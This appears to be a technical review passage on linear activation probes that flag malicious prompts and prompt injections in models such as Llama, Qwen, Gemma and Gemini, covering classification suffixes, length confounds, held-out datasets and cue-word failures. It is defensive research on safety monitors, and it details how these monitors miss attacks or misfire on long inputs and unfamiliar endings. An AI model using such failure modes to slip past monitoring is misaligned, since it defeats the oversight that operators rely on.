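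Tillman and Mossing suggest that the question leads the model to put information about the concept into the last token's hidden state. But adding the question also changes which token the probe reads. Without the question, the probe reads the end of the passage, which is sometimes in the middle of a message, whereas every input with the question ends the same way. The constant ending, the distance from the passage or the different layout could therefore explain part of the improvement.

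### Which part of the suffix helps

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, test these explanations using suffixes of controlled length that have the same opening but different requests. They apply a linear probe to the last token of the suffix in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. The data consist of up to 2,000 prompts from each of 13 benchmarks, nine of which contain malicious prompts.

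For each of those nine datasets, they train the probe without that dataset, then measure how well the probe ranks the held-out dataset's malicious prompts above a shared pool of benign ones. They need a shared pool because only four of the nine datasets have their own benign prompts. The table gives the average change in AUROC compared with no suffix, in points of 0.01.

| Suffix | What it adds | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
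|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | A fact about the ocean | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| Attend-only | A request to read the message carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Content-free A/B | A request to classify the input as A or B, without defining them | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| Named criterion | A request to classify the input as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

For Llama and Gemma, the A/B and named-criterion suffixes are statistically equivalent to within 2 points. David and Fomin conclude that the request to classify improves the ranking, whatever the criterion. But on Llama, asking for a classification by grammar raised AUROC by 2.00 points, while asking for one by length lowered it by 1.56. The gap between these two is almost as large as the main effect, so the criterion can matter even when it is unrelated to malice.

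The criterion also matters at a threshold where the probe wrongly flags at most 1% of benign prompts. On Llama, the suffix naming the criterion raised detection by 19.6 percentage points, while the A/B suffix lowered it by 8.4. The two suffixes raised detection by 24.2 and 17.6 points respectively on Gemma, and by 4.5 and 4.2 on Qwen. Detection at this threshold depends on a few high-scoring benign prompts, so David and Fomin treat the direction of the difference between the suffixes as more reliable than its size.

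### Why a neutral suffix is the right comparison

Any suffix moves the read token farther from the user's text and gives the model more positions at which to process that text. Comparing a classification suffix with no suffix would mix these effects with the effect of the suffix's wording. On Gemma, for example, even the irrelevant fact about the ocean raised AUROC by 1.29 points. A neutral suffix of similar length has the same general effects, so comparing the classification suffix with a neutral one gives better evidence about the wording.

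David and Fomin use the attend-only suffix as this baseline. The two classification suffixes, A/B and named-criterion, beat it in 38 of 52 comparisons (reported p = 0.0006). But each dataset is counted twice for each model, once per classification suffix, so the comparisons aren't independent and the p-value overstates the evidence. On Qwen, each classification suffix beat the attend-only one on only four of nine datasets, and David and Fomin don't claim a benefit from classification there.

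On Llama, the comparison depends heavily on Mosscap, a collection of prompt injections. The attend-only suffix lowered AUROC on Mosscap from 0.828 to 0.634. On the other eight datasets, it raised AUROC by an average of 1.9 points, while the named criterion raised it by 4.2. Without Mosscap, the named criterion's advantage over the attend-only suffix falls from 4.3 points to 2.2.

### Why the gains differ by model

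Qwen had the least room for improvement, with an average AUROC of 0.942 without a suffix, compared with 0.917 for Gemma and 0.897 for Llama. Across all 27 combinations of model and dataset, the gain from the named criterion correlates at −0.78 with the starting AUROC. David and Fomin note that part of this relationship is automatic because AUROC can't exceed 1. Random error also contributes, since a starting score that is too low by chance makes the gain look larger. Within Qwen alone, the correlation is only −0.29, and Qwen, unlike Llama, ran in a mode that generates reasoning before an answer. Its starting score may therefore not be the main reason for its small gains.

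David and Fomin also examined the direction from the average benign hidden state to the average malicious one. In Gemma without a suffix, the directions for different datasets were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18. The classification suffixes raised this to 0.90. A direction computed from the other datasets then separated benign from malicious inputs in a left-out dataset with an AUROC of about 0.93, up from 0.74 without a suffix.

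This alignment doesn't fully explain the gains. In Gemma, any suffix raised the AUROC to about 0.93, so alignment can't explain why the classification suffixes did better than the neutral one. In Llama, the directions already transferred with an AUROC of 0.93 without a suffix, yet Llama gained the most from the named criterion.

Both authors work for Zenity, a security vendor, as do all three people who wrote the earlier paper on typing errors. The company has a commercial interest in detecting malicious prompts effectively, so an independent replication would be valuable. The paper does report results for each dataset, including those where a suffix made detection worse.

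### When a suffix raises the score

A suffix can change what the model computes as well as which token the probe reads. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) separates these effects for truth directions, which distinguish true statements from false ones. Its prompt asks whether a statement is correct and ends with an "Answer" cue and a colon. For statements without a prompt, the probe reads a full stop. Replacing the prompt's colon with a full stop hardly changed the truth direction. Removing the "Answer" cue but keeping the question brought the direction close to the one for statements without a prompt. The read token's identity therefore could not explain the cue's effect on the hidden state.

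A higher score with a suffix is not evidence that the suffix removed a confound. The suffix's question may have led the model to make a judgement it would not otherwise have made, or the suffix may have made a surface feature easier for the probe to read. Removing a shortcut that helps the probe would normally lower its score on data where the shortcut still works.

David and Fomin don't claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself. They also can't tell whether a request to classify makes only malice easier to read or many properties of the input. They propose testing the same suffix on an unrelated target, such as the type of task. Token count could also be the target. If a probe predicts length better after the suffix than at the end of the chat template, the suffix has made length, a confound, easier to read, even though the probe reads the same token for every input.

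## Testing whether a trained probe survives new endings, lengths and sources

A probe that does well on held-out inputs from its training datasets may still fail on new text if it relies on a shortcut such as input length. The shortcut's association with the label can change, for example if long inputs are mostly positive in training but mostly negative in use. Its values can also fall outside the training range, for example if a probe trained on single questions has to score long documents. If that probe relies on length, it may give all the documents unusually high or low scores, even if their length is unrelated to their labels.

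### A good ranking with a bad threshold

Suppose a probe's score rises by 0.01 with each added token, and a researcher sets the threshold at 0 using inputs of 100 tokens. At that length, scores are normally distributed in each class with a standard deviation of 1, and average −2 for negatives and 2 for positives. At 1,000 tokens, every score is 900 × 0.01 = 9 higher.

| | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
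|---|---|---|
| Average score of negatives | −2 | 7 |
| Average score of positives | 2 | 11 |
| Negatives above the threshold of 0 | 2.3% | Almost 100% |
| AUROC among inputs of this length | 0.998 | 0.998 |

The probe ranks 1,000-token inputs just as well as before, but it flags nearly all of them. Raising the threshold to 9 would fix this but would miss almost every 100-token positive.

Mixing the two lengths also hides how well the probe ranks examples of the same length. If half the examples in each class have 100 tokens and half have 1,000, the overall AUROC is only about 0.75, because a quarter of the positive-negative pairs contain a short positive and a long negative, and the negative nearly always scores higher. AUROC therefore needs to be calculated within narrow length bins.

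Real scores are unlikely to rise by the same amount with each added token. Under uniform attention, for instance, the last token's weight on the first token falls about ten times as much between 10 and 100 tokens as between 100 and 1,000. Measuring the shift at several lengths is therefore safer than extrapolating from one. The shift can also be negative, which makes the probe miss positives instead of flagging negatives.

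### The tests in order

Each of these tests changes the input without changing what the label means. They are ordered from the smallest change to the largest, because a failure after a small change has fewer possible explanations.

| Change | What to report | What a failure points to |
|---|---|---|
| Different final punctuation | Score shift | The read token's identity, or other effects of the ending |
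| Neutral text added to both classes | Score shift for each amount of text | Length, or the content of the added text |
| Different chat template | Score shift and false positives at the old threshold | The read token, or the template text before it |
| Training on short inputs, testing on long ones | AUROC within length bins and false positives at the old threshold | Length, or content that differs between short and long inputs |
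| A whole dataset left out of training | AUROC within that dataset and false positives at the old threshold | Any difference between sources |

The score shift is an input's score after the change minus its score before the change. Dividing the shift by the standard deviation of the negatives' original scores makes it comparable between probes. If those original scores are normally distributed and the threshold is two standard deviations above their average, shifting every negative's score up by one standard deviation raises the false-positive rate from 2.3% to 15.9%.

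The average shift and its spread should be reported separately for positives and negatives, because a new threshold is enough only if nearly all inputs shift by the same amount.

Tests of punctuation, added text and templates can use the existing probe. Testing on longer inputs requires training a new probe on only the short ones, and testing on a new dataset requires training one on the remaining datasets. In both cases, the threshold should be set on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Estimating false-positive rates precisely requires many negatives. With 1,000 negatives, an estimate of 1% has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points.

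One test changes the final punctuation in both classes, for instance by replacing every question mark with a full stop. This suits a probe that detects malice, but not one that detects questions. If the probe reads at the punctuation token, the change affects both that token and the model's processing of the ending. Repeating the test with a fixed suffix keeps the read token constant, so any remaining shift must reach it through attention. This shift need not be small, as David and colleagues' tests with typing errors showed.

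Putting the same neutral passage before every input makes the inputs longer without changing their endings. The researcher can try 50, 200 and 800 tokens from at least two unrelated passages. If the probe's output shifts more as the added text gets longer, and the shift is similar across passages, this suggests that length is the cause. A shift that depends on the passage suggests that its content is the cause. The extraction code should pass its padding checks first, so that a change in padded width can't cause the shift.

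Changing one part of the chat template at a time shows which part affects the probe. Removing a system message changes the text before the read token but not the token itself, while removing the opening of the assistant's turn changes which token is read.

The choice of read token can greatly affect how well a probe transfers. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained separate probes for malicious prompts at two positions four tokens apart in Llama-3.1-8B's template, one that always holds the marker ending the user's turn and one that always holds a line break. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests left out of training, the marker probe detected 43% and the line-break probe 65%. On LLMail, a set of attacks hidden in emails, the marker probe detected 71% and the line-break probe 29%. Neither probe could use the read token's identity, so the difference must come from what the model had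 computed at each position.

### From short prompts to very long ones

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the clearest example of a failure on longer inputs. They trained probes on hidden states from Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using only short prompts for most of the probes. The long harmless test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly code from public repositories. The long attack prompts had a harmful request hidden in similar code.

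All of these probes combine scores or hidden states from many tokens, so none is a single-token probe. The table shows results for six of them, using thresholds chosen without long prompts.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe (a learned weighted average) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
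| Sum of 20 maximum scores | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest weighted average in any ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Design from an automated search | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

In the paper's results, the attention probe missed most long attacks and flagged no harmless prompts, although the paper describes it as overtriggering on long inputs. The probes that take maximum scores were the ones that overtriggered.

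Both failures can occur even if position doesn't affect the hidden states. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 10, and every token of harmless text scores −1. If the request is in a 200-token prompt, the average score is 4.5. If it is surrounded by 900,000 tokens of harmless code, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for code alone.

Taking the maximum avoids this dilution but gives the probe more chances of a false alarm. If each harmless token has a probability p of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of n tokens does so is:

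1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a million, this probability is 0.1% for 1,000 tokens and 59% for 900,000. The real increase would be smaller because the scores of neighbouring tokens are not independent, but the probability would still rise with length even if a token's position had no effect on its score.

A position effect would change the token scores themselves. One way to test for it is to place the same harmless 1,000-token passage at the start and the end of a long prompt and compare the maximum score within the passage. The passage has the same number of chances to produce a high score in both places, so a consistent difference must come from position or from the text before the passage. The error rates in the table can't separate these causes.

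A probe that reads only the last token has one chance of a false alarm per input, whatever the length, and does not average over tokens. If its scores shift on long inputs, the cause must lie in that token's hidden state. The hidden state could differ because of the position signal, different content, or weaker attention from the last token to the relevant part of the input.

Training on long prompts largely solved the problem for the attention probe but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The hidden states for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the accelerators' memory, so Kramár and colleagues had to keep moving data in and out. The resulting probe had an overall error of 2.38%, compared with 2.53% for the design from the automated search, whose weights they trained only on short prompts.

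Those two figures are weighted averages over nine test sets, most of which contain no long prompts. On the long prompts alone, training on long data gave lower error rates for both attacks and harmless text. A probe can also have a low overall figure despite failing badly on long attacks. The attention probe that missed 87.9% of them had an overall figure of only 3.53%, partly because false alarms on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as missed attacks.

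The comparison also slightly overstates what short data can do. The probe's weights came from short data, but its design came from a search by AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite and improve programs. The error rates that guided this search were measured partly on long prompts.

Smaller changes in length can be harmless. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognize conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. Their synthetic texts came in four lengths, from about 20 to 200 words. They found that training an attention probe on one length and testing it on another had no significant effect on accuracy. This tenfold range is far smaller than the range in the Gemini study, and the result doesn't directly apply to a last-token probe.

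### Leaving out a whole dataset

A random split puts text from every source in both the training and test sets. If one source contains only positives and another only negatives, a probe can score well by recognizing the source. Leaving a whole dataset out of training prevents the probe from learning that dataset's link between style and label.

Fomin's main experiment used about 105,000 prompts from 17 datasets, of which six were entirely malicious and five entirely benign. The probe for Llama-3.1-8B read the final-layer activation at the marker that ends the user's turn. The table compares ordinary cross-validation with training on all but one dataset and testing on the one left out.

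| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

In Llama, the probe always read the same token, so the token's identity could not have produced the 0.996 result. But a classifier trained on the same hidden states identified the source dataset with 89.1% accuracy, and it could have used length, format, topic and vocabulary to do so.

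The AUROC of 0.912 pools scores from all the left-out datasets, so it can fall because ranking within datasets got worse or because scores shifted between datasets. Evidence supports both explanations. David and colleagues used the same method with 29 datasets. On the seven that contain both classes, their best probe design averaged an AUROC of 0.918 within each dataset, compared with 0.998 on familiar data. Shifts between datasets can't explain that loss, and a new threshold couldn't repair it, although their neutral suffix did improve detection on left-out datasets.

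Fomin's results also suggest that scores shifted between datasets. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the probe flagged 0.4% of prompts from Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions, when that dataset was left out, and 17.4% of the Enron emails when they were left out. Both datasets are entirely benign, so these are all false positives. Fomin reports that the best threshold varied widely between left-out datasets.

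A failure on a left-out dataset doesn't identify the confound. Fomin removed the 16 directions in the hidden states that best distinguished the datasets. Overall accuracy fell by 1.75 percentage points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Detection rose by 21.4 points on LLMail but fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in the output of software tools. The directions that identify a prompt's source apparently overlap with those that help detect malicious prompts. Six other attempts to close the gap, such as reweighting the datasets, changed accuracy by at most one point.

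The test is also easier when the left-out dataset resembles one used for training. HarmBench resembles AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, so a probe can learn from one how to recognize the other. Detection across the two was 71.1% when each was left out in turn, but 44.6% when both were left out together. Removing exact copies of prompts shared between datasets before the split also makes the test stricter. Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts had such copies in another dataset, all of them benign.

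### Accuracy on one class at a time

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found much larger failures in probes that read the last token in the final layer. They trained each probe on benign instructions from the Alpaca dataset and malicious prompts from one other dataset, then tested it on three unseen datasets. When the malicious prompts came from BeaverTailsEval, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B was 99.5% accurate on held-out prompts from its training datasets. On the unseen datasets, its accuracy fell to 86.0% for benign prompts from Dolly, 29.0% for malicious prompts from HarmBench and 41.7% for malicious prompts from AdvBench.

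Across seven models and two malicious training sets, accuracy ranged from 79.2% to 95.2% on benign prompts from Dolly, but from 0.0% to 30.5% on malicious prompts from HarmBench. The probes classified most new prompts as benign. This would happen if the new malicious prompts scored below the old threshold but still above most benign prompts, or if the probes could no longer separate the two classes.

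Because each unseen dataset contains only one class, its accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations. Combining two datasets gives limits on the AUROC. At the old threshold, the Llama probe flagged a share t = 0.29 of HarmBench and a share f = 0.14 of Dolly. Any ranking consistent with those rates satisfies:

t(1 − f) ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − f(1 − t)

The AUROC could therefore be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.90. At 0.90, much of the failure would come from the threshold, while at 0.25 the ranking would be worse than chance. Reporting the AUROC for HarmBench against Dolly would show where that pair falls in this range.

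In another experiment, the researchers used GPT-4o to replace the harmful words in malicious prompts, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread", while trying to keep the grammar and length the same. A Llama probe trained on Alpaca and the original AdvBench classified 79.4% of these harmless versions as malicious. After GPT-4o paraphrased them, the probe classified only 4.0% as malicious.

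Wang and colleagues conclude that the probe had learned patterns of instruction instead of harmfulness. The experiment does show that the probe relied heavily on something that the word replacement preserved but the paraphrase did not. But a paraphrase can change the ending, length and vocabulary together, so the result doesn't show which of these the probe used.

### Cue words and the read token

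A cue word anywhere in the input can affect the score even when the read token is constant. To test for this, the researcher has to replace the cue word, rather than the final punctuation, while keeping the ending and token count the same.

McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe classified a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and removing "emergency" reversed the classification. The word was in the middle of the message, so the final token did not cause the high-stakes classification. Similarly, probes tested by Wang and colleagues flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with threatening words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

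Wang and colleagues' other results may also depend on the read token. They don't mention using a chat template, so the last token could have varied between prompts. When they trained probes on the first layer instead of the last, accuracy on familiar data was still 94.2% to 97.9% in three models. They describe this layer as coming "after embedding", which could mean two things. If it is the embedding output, the probe could have used only the last token's identity. If it is the output of the first attention layer, the probe could also have used information from other words. A layer-0 baseline would show how much of the accuracy is due to the last token's identity.

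Comparisons between probes and classifiers based on word counts should include new data. Wang and colleagues found that a word-count classifier did nearly as well as their probes, but they tested it only on familiar datasets. McKenzie and colleagues compared their attention probe with a word-frequency classifier on new datasets, and the probe did far better. The probe had therefore learned more than that classifier could get from word frequencies, although a single word could mislead the probe.

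### Why the last token did poorly in the high-stakes study

McKenzie and colleagues also compared ways of combining information across tokens in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained probes on synthetic texts and tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes, conversations between doctors and patients, and requests that involve software tools. The best probes took a plain or weighted average over all the tokens. They write that the last-token probe "consistently performs poorly".

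They suggest that recognizing high stakes often depends on every token in the conversation, and that only the averaging probes take all of them into account. But the last token can attend to the whole conversation, so its hidden state could contain the same information. The model may not collect it there if it doesn't help predict the next token.

The new datasets also differ from the training texts in format and length, and probably in how they end. A last-token probe reads one hidden state, so an unfamiliar ending could shift its score a lot, while an average over hundreds of tokens would change much less. The comparison between probes did not isolate the effect of any of these differences.

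A useful next experiment would be to add the same neutral suffix to every training and test input, then retrain both kinds of probe. If the last-token probe then did as well as the averaging probes, differences in endings would be a plausible cause of the original gap, although the suffix would also give the model more positions at which to gather information. If the last-token probe still did poorly among inputs of similar length, neither the read token's identity nor input length would be a likely explanation. The information might then be missing from the last token's hidden state, or present in a form that keeps a linear probe from transferring to new datasets.
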